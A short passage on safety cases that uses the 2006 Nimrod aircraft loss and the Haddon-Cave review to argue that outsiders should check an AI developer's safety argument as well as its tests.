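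Older industries have used safety cases for decades, with some bad failures. In 2006 a fire brought down a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recently completed safety case, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. In 2009 a government-commissioned review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. A developer about to launch a model has a similar temptation to assume the model is safe, so an outsider needs to check the argument as well as the tests.
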